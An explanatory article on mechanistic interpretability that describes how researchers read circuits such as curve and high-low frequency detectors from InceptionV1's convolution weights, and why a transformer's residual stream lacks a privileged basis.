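# Reading circuits from weights in convolutional networks and in transformers

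## What has to be true before weights can be read

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A network consists of a layout, which engineers design, and a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts and which then stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight, but a value such as 0.37 does not by itself show what the weight is for.

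Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless explained parts of an image classifier, InceptionV1, from its weights. They published their work in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. The thread opened on 10 March 2020 with the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) and ran until April 2021. Distill introduced it on the premise that a group of people could go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time.

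The second project concerns language models. Anthropic started its Transformer Circuits thread in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). They wrote that nobody had yet attempted a comparable project for transformers, the architecture behind language models, and found that transformers required a rather different approach from the one that had worked on InceptionV1. The thread is still running, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) appeared there in June. Chris Olah worked on both projects, as first author of *Zoom In* and corresponding author of the 2021 paper.

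### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, each number in the new list belongs to a neuron. The neuron multiplies every number in the old list by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function:

a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the values of the earlier neurons, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the bias, a constant, and a is the neuron's activation, the amount by which it "fires" on this input. InceptionV1 uses an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Activations are therefore never negative, so a positive weight always means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that the earlier neuron inhibits it. Activation functions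 make depth useful, because without them all the layers would multiply out into a single layer, but they also make it hard to follow an influence through several layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Sometimes one neuron represents it. More generally a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of the neurons in a layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as a sum

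x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

in which Wᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and xᵢ is the strength of that feature on the present input. That networks work this way is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, and most of the work on circuits takes it for granted.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and their co-authors consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. The third, which they prefer, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

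A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that jointly compute something. The circuits Olah and his co-authors studied in InceptionV1 often had fewer than a dozen features.

An activation vector is a list of coordinates, and its basis is the set of axes they refer to. The vector (3, −4) lies 3 units along one axis and −4 along the other, and it would have different coordinates if the axes were rotated. Often the choice of axes makes no difference, but ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), and would give a different result if applied along rotated axes. An operation like this makes the existing axes special, which encourages features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged and reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one feature, but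 without one there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything.

### The layout of a convolutional network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into categories (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). Its main layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube. Two of its dimensions are the horizontal and vertical position in the image, and the third is the channel, which identifies the detector. In the Circuits thread, "neuron" usually means a whole channel.

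The weights between two such layers form an array with four indices:

[relative x position, relative y position, input channel, output channel]

To compute output channel o at position (x, y), the layer looks at a small window of the previous layer around that position, multiplies every activation in the window by the matching weight, and adds up:

aₒ(x, y) = ReLU( Σ W[dx, dy, i, o] · aᵢ(x + dx, y + dy) + bₒ )

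The sum runs over all offsets dx and dy in the window and all input channels i. W does not depend on the position (x, y), so the same weights detect something in the top left corner of a photograph and in the middle.

The weights between one input channel and one output channel form a small grid, with 25 numbers for a 5×5 window. The grid shows how the position of the input feature affects the later neuron. If the input channel detects wheels, and the grid has positive numbers along the bottom and values near zero elsewhere, the later neuron fires more when there are wheels in the lower part of its window. Curve detectors, the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1, can be read this way.

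### The layout of a decoder-only transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are decoder-only transformers. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *Transformers for software engineers*, by an Anthropic researcher who blogs as nelhage, uses those dimensions to explain the parts of a transformer.

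The first part is the token embedding, a table with one vector for each of roughly 50,000 possible tokens. In GPT-3 each vector has 12,288 numbers. A token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum, with one vector per position, that every later layer reads from and adds to.

The tokens' streams then pass through 96 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each attention layer in GPT-3 has 96 heads. Each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, divides its attention among them, and adds some information from their streams to the current token's stream. Information passes from one token to another only through attention heads.

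An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, which makes 49,152 per layer in GPT-3 and about 4.7 million in the whole model. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, applies an activation function to the result, and adds its output weights, scaled by the function's output, to the stream.

After the last block, the unembedding turns the stream into predictions. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the stream is the token's score, or logit. A final step converts the scores into probabilities. Layer normalization rescales the stream vector before each layer reads from it. Elhage and colleagues can fold this operation into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

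Transformers differ from InceptionV1 in two ways that matter for reading weights. First, no weight directly connects an MLP neuron in one block to a neuron in the next. The earlier neuron has only weights into the residual stream, and the later one has only weights out of it. Second, no activation function acts on the stream itself, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior. By this argument, the stream has no privileged basis, though the neurons inside an MLP layer do.

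### Weights, activations and attributions

A researcher can look at three kinds of numbers in a network. Weights are part of the network itself and stay the same for every input. Activations depend on the input. Attributions also depend on the input, and they measure how much of a later value is due to a particular earlier unit.

An invented example shows the difference between weights and attributions. A "dog" neuron with ReLU and no bias receives input from an "ear" neuron with weight 2 and a "wheel" neuron with weight −1. On the first photograph, the ear neuron has activation 3 and the wheel neuron has activation 1. The attributions are 6 to the ear and −1 to the wheel, so the dog neuron's activation is 5. On the second photograph, the ear neuron has activation 0 and the wheel neuron has activation 4. The weighted sum is −4, so ReLU outputs 0. The ear's attribution is 0, although its weight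 is still 2.

The weights in this example support the claim that ears push the dog neuron up and wheels push it down in every photograph, including those nobody has tried. They don't show how often ears appear in real photographs or whether an ear affected a given result. The activations record what happened on one photograph but don't explain it. The attributions explain the result for that photograph, but they depend on a rule for assigning credit, and rules differ. On the second photograph, one rule could credit the wheel with −4, its contribution to the sum. Another could equally give it no credit, because a slightly weaker wheel signal would still have left the output at zero.

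People who ask for an explanation often want an attribution. Google's 2018 blog post announcing the research article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a network that detects a floppy ear and then raises the probability that the picture shows a Labrador retriever or a beagle. Learning how the network treats ears in general would require repeating the attribution over many pictures or reading the network's weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) make the same distinction for language models, between attribution graphs, which explain the model's behaviour on a specific example, and "global" analysis, which supports reasoning about the model more broadly. The two approaches can overlap. According to *Circuit Insights*, a 2026 conference paper, transcoders (sparse models that learn to imitate an MLP layer) let researchers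 split an attribution into input-dependent and input-independent components.

### Three conditions for reading a circuit

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare reading weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the instructions and the neurons are variables whose names have been lost. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, adds that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. *Visualizing Weights* discusses three obstacles to making sense of weights in the middle of a network, and overcoming each one is a condition for reading them.

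The first condition is that the units at both ends of the weight have a known meaning. At a network's inputs and outputs, the meaning is already known. The first layer of an image model connects directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so researchers have long displayed first-layer weights as images. The last layer ends in named categories. A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens. For the units in between, researchers have to establish the meaning, usually with feature visualization, which searches for an image that makes the neuron fire strongly, and by looking through the dataset for images that do so. Ideally this evidence is independent of the weights being interpreted, since otherwise the reading can be circular. The separation is never complete because, as Olah grants, a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it.

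Weights are also easier to read if each unit has only one meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

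The second condition is a weight that links the two units. Neighbouring layers of a convolutional network have such weights, but for layers further apart the researcher has to construct one by multiplying the intermediate weights together, which is exact only if no activation function intervenes. Researchers usually have to do this in a transformer, because every connection between layers runs through the residual stream. Attention complicates this further, because how much one token's information affects another depends on the text.

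Finally, the weights have to be few enough, and arranged clearly enough, for a person to take in. A neuron with a 5×5 window over 256 input channels has 6,400 input weights, but these fall into 256 grids that can each be viewed as a picture. Voss and colleagues generally look only at the grids with the largest weights, which leaves out a long tail of small ones. They do not know how much of the explanation lies in that tail, and they suspect it could be important because of polysemantic neurons. The problem is much worse in transformers. Between two MLP layers of GPT-3 there are about 2.4 billion pairs of neurons, one from each layer, and no spatial grid to sort the pairs into pictures. One response is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers held most weights at zero during training so that each neuron kept only a few connections, and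 found that making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability somewhat.

A reading that meets all three conditions is still a hypothesis about the network. Olah and colleagues propose testing it by editing the circuit's weights, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change. This test doesn't require agreement on what counts as a good explanation.

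## Reading a circuit from InceptionV1's convolution weights

To read a circuit in InceptionV1, a researcher first chooses a neuron and works out what it detects. The researcher then finds the earlier channels with the largest weights into that neuron and draws each channel's weights as a small grid. Knowing what each channel detects, the researcher describes the computation in words and tests that description on the network. Curve detectors are a natural example. Layer mixed3b contains ten of them, each of which fires for curves in one orientation. Researchers at OpenAI expected to understand this family in a week but spent months on it.

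### Finding out what the neuron detects

The photographs that make a neuron fire most strongly can mislead about what it detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discusses neuron 409 of layer mixed4b, whose top photographs show dogs' heads. A detector of snouts, or of a fur texture that occurs only on heads, could have the same top photographs. Feature visualization helps to separate these possibilities. It starts from random noise, so whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. For neuron 409, the image shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which fits a head detector better than a snout detector.

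A finished visualization shows only an extreme case, though, and a neuron might respond to something quite different at moderate strength. To check mixed3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer mixed3b), the OpenAI researchers sampled photographs across its whole range of activations. Clear curves in the expected orientation caused the strongest activations. Curves that were too flat, had a corner or were at a slightly wrong angle caused weaker ones, and curves more than 45 degrees off inhibited the neuron most. One researcher also sorted over 800 photographs by hand and found that curves and imperfect curves supplied about 55 percent of the neuron's average activation. That figure may understate its response to curves, because many of the photographs he had put in other groups turned out to contain faint ones.

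Photographs don't come labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves and varied these properties systematically. Simple drawings raised the curve detectors' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Color and brightness made little difference. Tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the response a great deal, so the detectors are fragile. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one detector's activation fell as the next one's rose, as expected if the neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

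These are four of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues give about what a neuron detects, and none of the four involves reading weights. The other three concern how the neuron is built from earlier neurons, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can rebuild it by hand. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence does not completely rule out a rare second stimulus that also makes a curve detector fire.

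### Reading a 5×5 grid

A neuron in mixed3b has a grid of weights for every channel of mixed3a, and the researcher starts with the largest. A common measure of a grid's size is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

An invented grid shows why 25 weights can be legible:

```
+1.00  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25
-0.25  +1.00  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25
-0.25  -0.25  +1.00  -0.25  -0.25
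-0.25  -0.25  -0.25  +1.00  -0.25
-0.25  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25  +1.00
```

Suppose the input channel detects dark spots, with activation 1 where there is a spot and 0 elsewhere. A dark line along the matching diagonal covers the five cells with weight +1, so the weighted sum is 5. A line along the opposite diagonal covers the central cell and four cells with weight −0.25, so the sum is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. A completely dark window also gives 0, because the twenty negative weights cancel the five positive ones. If the matching line shifts sideways by one cell, it covers four negative cells and the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron therefore detects a line at one angle in one place, as a reader could guess from the grid.

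The weights are easy to read mostly because of their layout. Neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring places in the image, so a diagonal of large weights corresponds to a diagonal in the image. If the same numbers were written as a list, with a 1 in places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, few readers would see a line. The reader also needs to know what the input channel detects. If it detected green patches, the same grid would make a detector of green diagonals. Channels have no spatial order, so channel 12 is no closer to channel 13 than to channel 200. This is why researchers draw a separate grid for each channel.

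The learned curve detectors can be read the same way. Layer mixed3a contains simpler curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues show the grid of weights from one of these to a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. They interpret this as a search for "tangent curves". A short curve along the tangent roughly fits each stretch of a longer curve, so the early detector fires at point after point along the arc, and the later neuron adds up these responses. Detectors of straight lines that follow the arc also add to the total. Early detectors with the opposing orientation have negative weights along the arc, so curves that bend the other way reduce it.

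The finer details of the grids fit this description. When the earlier and later detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc that the earlier detector matches better. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the later detector. Olah and his co-authors call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. Because of the symmetry, a researcher who understands one curve detector largely understands all ten.

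Some photographs are easier to explain in these terms than others. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) compares how much excitation and inhibition mixed3b:379 receives from different photographs. Plain patches of color produce neither. Some photographs produce both from separate places, with a matching curve in one spot and an inhibitory curve in another, and the weights explain these well. In others, both come from the same region, so heatmaps of excitation and inhibition highlight the same spot, which makes these photographs harder to interpret.

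Reading separate grids becomes tedious when a neuron has many important inputs. For such cases, *Visualizing Weights* gives an overview by applying feature visualization to the weighted mix of channels at each position in the convolution window. For a car neuron, the pictures show car windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The overview is quick to read, but it fails when one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture cannot show them separately.

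### Testing the reading by editing and rebuilding

A researcher can test a reading of a circuit by editing the network if the reading implies a clear prediction. Olah and colleagues describe a suitable circuit for detecting dogs' heads, which spans four layers. Through much of the circuit, one set of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirror-image set detects heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Neurons at the end respond to both directions. If the network keeps the directions separate, deleting a neuron for right-facing heads should harm its performance on animals facing right. Olah reports that the network misclassified animals facing right without its detector for a right-facing head and neck.

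Rebuilding a circuit is a harder test, because the builder has to supply every weight. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the curve detectors without copying the weights from InceptionV1. Olah calls the result a "clean room reimplementation" and describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

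The hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters, but a few rules generate them. Its early neurons are Gabor filters, which detect edges at a particular angle. These combine into rough line detectors, which combine into proper line detectors and early curve detectors. Those two combine into the final curve detectors. Each step uses the tangent pattern, with positive weights where the simpler shape lies along the more complex one. Each family contains rotated copies of one design, so the program can define each pattern once and rotate it.

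Cammarata and his co-authors then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the responses. They found that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) goes further and concludes from the resemblance that the researchers' account accurately reflects how the curve circuit in InceptionV1 is organized. Matching responses alone could not establish this, since different mechanisms can respond alike to the same drawings. The argument is much stronger when combined with the grids, which show the tangent pattern in the learned weights.

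InceptionV1's curve detectors tolerate changes in color and texture better than the hand-written ones do. The tangent rule is therefore enough to produce a curve detector, but it does not capture everything the learned weights do.

### Jumping over bottleneck layers

InceptionV1 does not store the weights shown in the curve example's grids. Its mixed layers have parallel branches with different window sizes. In the 5×5 branch, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the previous layer's channels to a much smaller number, so the 5×5 convolution needs less computation. The stored 5×5 weights connect this bottleneck to the curve detectors. The bottleneck's channels are often polysemantic because they carry so much information, so a grid drawn from one of them would be hard to interpret.

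The solution is to multiply the two sets of weights together:

V[dx, dy, i, o] = Σ W₅ₓ₅[dx, dy, b, o] · W₁ₓ₁[b, i]

Here i is a channel of the earlier layer, o is the later neuron, and the sum runs over the bottleneck channels b. *Visualizing Weights* calls the result expanded weights. For example, suppose an early curve channel has weights of 2 and −1 into two bottleneck channels, and those channels have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 into the later neuron at some position. The expanded weight at that position is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7.

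This calculation ignores the ReLU at the bottleneck. If the second bottleneck channel is already at zero on some photograph, the early curve channel can't push it any lower, and the true effect is 1.0. The expanded weight is the effect when every bottleneck channel is active, so it approximates the effect on any particular photograph.

In practice, researchers usually replace each non-linear operation with the closest linear one and compute the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier layer, rather than doing the multiplication by hand. The gradient measures how much the later neuron changes for a small change in each earlier activation. The same code works across one layer or several, and researchers do not need to know how the model stores its weights.

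Expanding weights across more than a bottleneck sometimes reveals a simpler pattern. The neuron mixed3b:208 receives its strongest weights from several mixed3a neurons that distinguish black and white from color. These weights describe how it combines those inputs but do not make their combined effect obvious. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that the neuron fires when there is no color in the center of its window.

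### Reducing many grids to two factors

Some groups of neurons share so many inputs that drawing every grid would repeat the same information. High-low frequency detectors are one such group. They respond where a finely textured area borders a smooth or blurred one, such as the edge between an object in focus and a background out of focus. "Frequency" here means how rapidly an image varies from place to place, so fine texture has high frequency. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen of these detectors in mixed3a.

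In mixed3a:110, one of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, most of the strong weight grids from conv2d2 either excite on the left and inhibit on the right or do the reverse. The channels with one pattern mostly detect fine textures, and those with the opposite pattern mostly detect smooth ones. Schubert and his co-authors found that all the high-low frequency detectors take input from the same two groups of channels and differ only in how that input is arranged in space.

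They checked this impression with a variant of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns:

W[i, p] ≈ c₁[i] · s₁[p] + c₂[i] · s₂[p]

Here i indexes the input channels, and p indexes the positions in the windows of all the neurons under study. c₁[i] is channel i's share in the first factor, and s₁[p] is that factor's weight at position p. The method is called "one-sided" because only the channel shares c have to be nonnegative, and the spatial weights s can have either sign. A reader can look at two spatial grids per neuron instead of one for every input channel.

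The factorization always returns two factors when set to return two, so their meaning needs separate evidence. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for one factor and a generic smooth one for the other. The researchers also tested the factors on rotated single-frequency patterns, and the responses depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the angle. In the spatial grids, one factor excites almost exactly where the other inhibits. A high-low frequency detector therefore gets its orientation mostly from the placement of unoriented texture detectors on opposite sides of the window, rather than from inputs that already have an orientation.

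One channel, conv2d2:181, fits less neatly. It already detects a contrast between textures, so it might have contributed its own orientation, but its weights into one high-low detector look like those of an ordinary fine-texture channel. The bottleneck, whose structure is very similar to the factorization, might also make the two factors look cleaner than they would otherwise. However, Schubert and his co-authors recovered similar factors from AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including models without such a bottleneck.

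Factorization suits a family of neurons that draws on a few shared features. It is also useful as a first look at unfamiliar weights. *Visualizing Weights* suggests reducing the input channels to three factors and displaying them as red, green and blue. The resulting picture shows whether a neuron's weights have spatial structure, though it doesn't explain what the neuron does. Factors have drawbacks for detailed analysis. A factor can mix unrelated things, just as a neuron can. ReLU acts on neurons, not factors, which complicates reasoning about non-linear effects. And if every neuron has its own factors, the researcher has to translate them back into neurons before combining separate readings into a larger circuit.

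### When large influences cancel and small ones add up

High-low frequency detectors themselves feed into boundary detectors in the next layer. One of these, mixed3b:345, fires at a vertical boundary regardless of which side has the fine texture. A simplified version of the circuit shows how expanded weights can miss a strong influence. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right:

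left detector = ReLU(L − R)

right detector = ReLU(R − L)

boundary = left detector + right detector

With fine texture only on the left, L = 1 and R = 0, so the left detector and the boundary neuron both have activation 1. With fine texture only on the right, the right detector fires instead and the boundary neuron again has activation 1. Adding texture on the left strengthens the boundary neuron's response when the left side already has more texture and weakens it when the right side has more. The expanded weights don't show this effect because, without the ReLUs, the sum becomes (L − R) + (R − L) = 0. Both expanded weights are therefore zero, as they would be if texture had no effect on the boundary neuron.

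*Visualizing Weights* gives an example from InceptionV1. Neuron conv2d2:89 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that contribute to mixed3b:345, but this influence cancels out in the expanded weights between the two neurons. The article suggests looking at the gradient on a particular image, finding the largest gradient that any image can produce, or sorting the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. When the neurons in between have a known meaning, it is simpler to read one layer at a time. The cancellation is easy to spot in the separate grids, and the main reason to skip a layer is that its channels are hard to interpret.

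Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Such weights can matter together. If 250 channels each contributed 0.02 with the same sign, they would add 5 to the weighted sum, as much as the matching line in the invented grid. If the signs were random, they would typically change the sum by only about 0.3. A researcher who has read only the largest grids cannot tell which case applies. The hand-written network's trouble with color and texture is some reason to take the smaller weights seriously, since they may provide part of the tolerance it lacks.

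### Car weights into dog neurons

The procedure assumes that a researcher can name the neurons at both ends of a weight, but polysemantic neurons violate this assumption. One example from Olah and colleagues is mixed4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shape they have in common.

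Olah and his co-authors also traced weights into neurons of this kind. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, and its weights are easy to read, with wheels at the bottom of the convolution window and car windows at the top. In the next layer, this neuron connects to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to the more refined car detector one might expect.

Olah and his co-authors conclude that the car neuron has a positive weight to a dog neuron because the later layer stores the car feature across neurons that it also uses for dogs, which is a case of superposition. On this reading, the weight doesn't mean that the network treats a car as evidence of a dog. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still use the overall pattern of activations to distinguish them. Mixed4c had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing in the next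 layer can't be due to difficulty in distinguishing them.

Someone reading weights can misinterpret a correct, legible grid if the receiving neuron's name is incomplete. By the time of Olah's slides, the OpenAI team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. Many of the remaining neurons might never get a simple name, however long someone studied them.

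### Features that no single neuron represents

The early layers had gaps too. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover the circle evenly, and at some orientations none of them fires strongly. The OpenAI researchers had noticed this and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, helped fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied curve detection with sparse autoencoders, which learn to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which can involve many neurons. She trained them on the first five layers studied in the Circuits thread and tested the resulting curve features with the kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did.

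The autoencoder split a double curve neuron, mixed3b:359, mainly into two single curve features and another double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activity. As the penalty grew, the double curve feature became weaker and the single curve features became stronger, which supports her suspicion. Even a neuron whose meaning seems clear can combine features. The boundary detector mixed3b:376 prefers fur on one side, and the autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary feature and one for boundaries with fur.

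Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without systematically measuring how typical they are. Her initial experiments looked at only one branch in each of the two mixed layers because she assumed that a feature would stay within the branch whose window suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b contradicted this assumption, since even the feature most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. The features she had found remained valid, but the single-branch autoencoders must have missed others.

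Gorton's next paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), dealt with the families that the OpenAI team had sorted by hand. Gorton trained a related model to predict mixed3b's activations for an image in 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror reflection. The model's features formed clusters that largely matched the families from the Circuits thread and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The model also recovered the symmetry of the shapes, since a line feature matched itself after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full turn. These results give the hand-sorted families some independent support, although Gorton notes that researchers no longer favor analysing individual neurons.

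Once features are directions, the weight between them has to combine many neuron-to-neuron weights. Olah and colleagues had already defined it in 2020:

weight = n₁ W n₂ᵀ

The vector n₁ lists how much each earlier neuron contributes to the earlier feature, n₂ does the same for the later neurons and feature, and W contains the weights between the neurons. In a convolutional layer, the calculation gives one number per position, so the result is again a grid. A researcher can read this grid as before, but its weights no longer give the exact input to an activation function, because ReLU still acts on the neurons.

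Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extends the study of feature circuits to the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had hindered the original project. In one circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and animals facing right both connect to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which connects to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Besides the weight formula, Bozoukov describes finding such links by removing the activation vector most related to an earlier feature and seeing which later feature corresponds to the largest change. This experiment shows an influence but doesn't explain it through weights. The paper gives selected examples, so it doesn't establish how much of these layers could be read the way Olah and his co-authors read the curve detectors.

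## Why residual-stream coordinates cannot be read like neurons

Nothing in a transformer's architecture sets one coordinate of the residual stream apart from any other direction in the space. A researcher used to reading curve detectors might collect the passages that make coordinate 700 of GPT-3's residual stream largest and look for what they share. This kind of search sometimes led to a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, but in the residual stream it may find no meaningful pattern.

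### Rotating the stream without changing the model

The components of a transformer interact with the stream only by reading from it and writing to it. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Both operations are linear, ignoring layer normalization for now.

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. An early component writes the vector (1, 0), and a later one reads the stream by taking its dot product with (2, 0), which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Someone inspecting this model would conclude that the first coordinate carries the information and the second is unused.

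If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the early component writes (1/√2, 1/√2), about (0.71, 0.71), and the later one reads with (√2, √2), about (1.41, 1.41). The dot product is still 1 + 1 = 2, so the later component receives the same number even though the message is now spread equally over both coordinates.

The same trick works on a whole model. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, which undoes the rotation. Replace every matrix B that writes to the stream with RB, and every matrix A that reads from it with ARᵀ. The embedding counts as a write and the unembedding as a read. The stream vector x then becomes Rx, and a component that used to compute Ax now computes

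ARᵀRx = Ax

Suppose we rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it to compensate. The numbers in the stream change, but every attention pattern, MLP activation and prediction stays the same on every text. If coordinate 700 stood for French text in the original model, that information would be spread over thousands of coordinates in the rotated one. Since the two models behave identically, the training objective does not favor either. This is why Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis.

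Without layer normalization, the residual stream's coordinates could be stretched as well as rotated without changing what the model computes. For example, we could double the first coordinate of everything written to the stream and halve the weights that read that coordinate. The size of a coordinate would then be as arbitrary as its position in the list. Layer normalization rules out most such stretching because it rescales the stream according to its length, and stretching generally changes that length, while rotation doesn't.

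A ReLU layer allows much less freedom in choosing axes than the residual stream does. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative coordinate, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A rotation around a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and adjusting the neighboring weights cannot in general undo the change. Reordering the neurons along with their weights, or scaling a neuron up and its outgoing weights down to match, preserves the network's output, but neither change mixes neurons together. What neuron 379 detects therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, even if the answer is complicated.

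### Which vectors have axes worth inspecting

Elhage and colleagues go through the vectors in a transformer and mark which ones have a privileged basis:

| Vector | What one coordinate refers to | Privileged basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, written as a 1 among zeros | An entry in the vocabulary | Yes |
| Logits | An entry in the vocabulary | Yes |
| Attention pattern | A position in the text | Yes |
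| MLP activations | A neuron | Yes |
| Residual stream | Nothing fixed by the layout | No |
| Output of an attention head or MLP layer | The same axes as the stream | No |
| Queries and keys | Nothing fixed by the layout | No |
| Values | Nothing fixed by the layout | No |

Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 coordinates, that an attention head computes from the residual stream. The head uses the dot product of one token's query and another token's key to set how much the first token attends to the second, and the values hold the information it moves. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves every dot product unchanged. Rotating the values has no effect if the head's output matrix undoes the rotation. Each head can have its own rotation, so coordinate 5 of one head's keys does not correspond to coordinate 5 of another's.

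Models that use rotary attention, a popular way to make heads sensitive to the distance between two tokens, are an exception. Rotary attention rotates fixed pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This distinguishes the pairs from one another but does not give any single coordinate a meaning. The models in the 2021 paper handled position differently.

A privileged basis fixes what a coordinate refers to, but the reason for a large value can still be surprising. In attention patterns, for example, a large value at the first position often means that the head is doing nothing. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token of a text receives 52 percent of all attention in GPT2-Medium, averaged over its heads, though the first token is rarely that informative. Softmax, the function that produces the pattern,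 forces a head's attention to add up to 1, so the attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. In otherwise identical small models, changing softmax so that the total could be less than 1 reduced the first token's share from 46 percent to 4 percent.

The transformer's linear residual stream is unusual among neural networks. The most similar architecture in wide use is the ResNet, an image model whose layers also add their results to a running sum. But ResNets apply non-linear activation functions to the sum or whenever a layer reads from it, and these functions act on each channel separately. A ResNet's channels are therefore reasonable candidates for features in a way that a transformer's stream coordinates are not.

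### How the work differs from InceptionV1

The residual stream's lack of a privileged basis is one of several reasons Elhage and colleagues say the Circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. Their 2021 paper still recommends the neuron-by-neuron procedure for MLP layers, but the residual stream, which carries information between layers, has no neurons for that procedure to start from.

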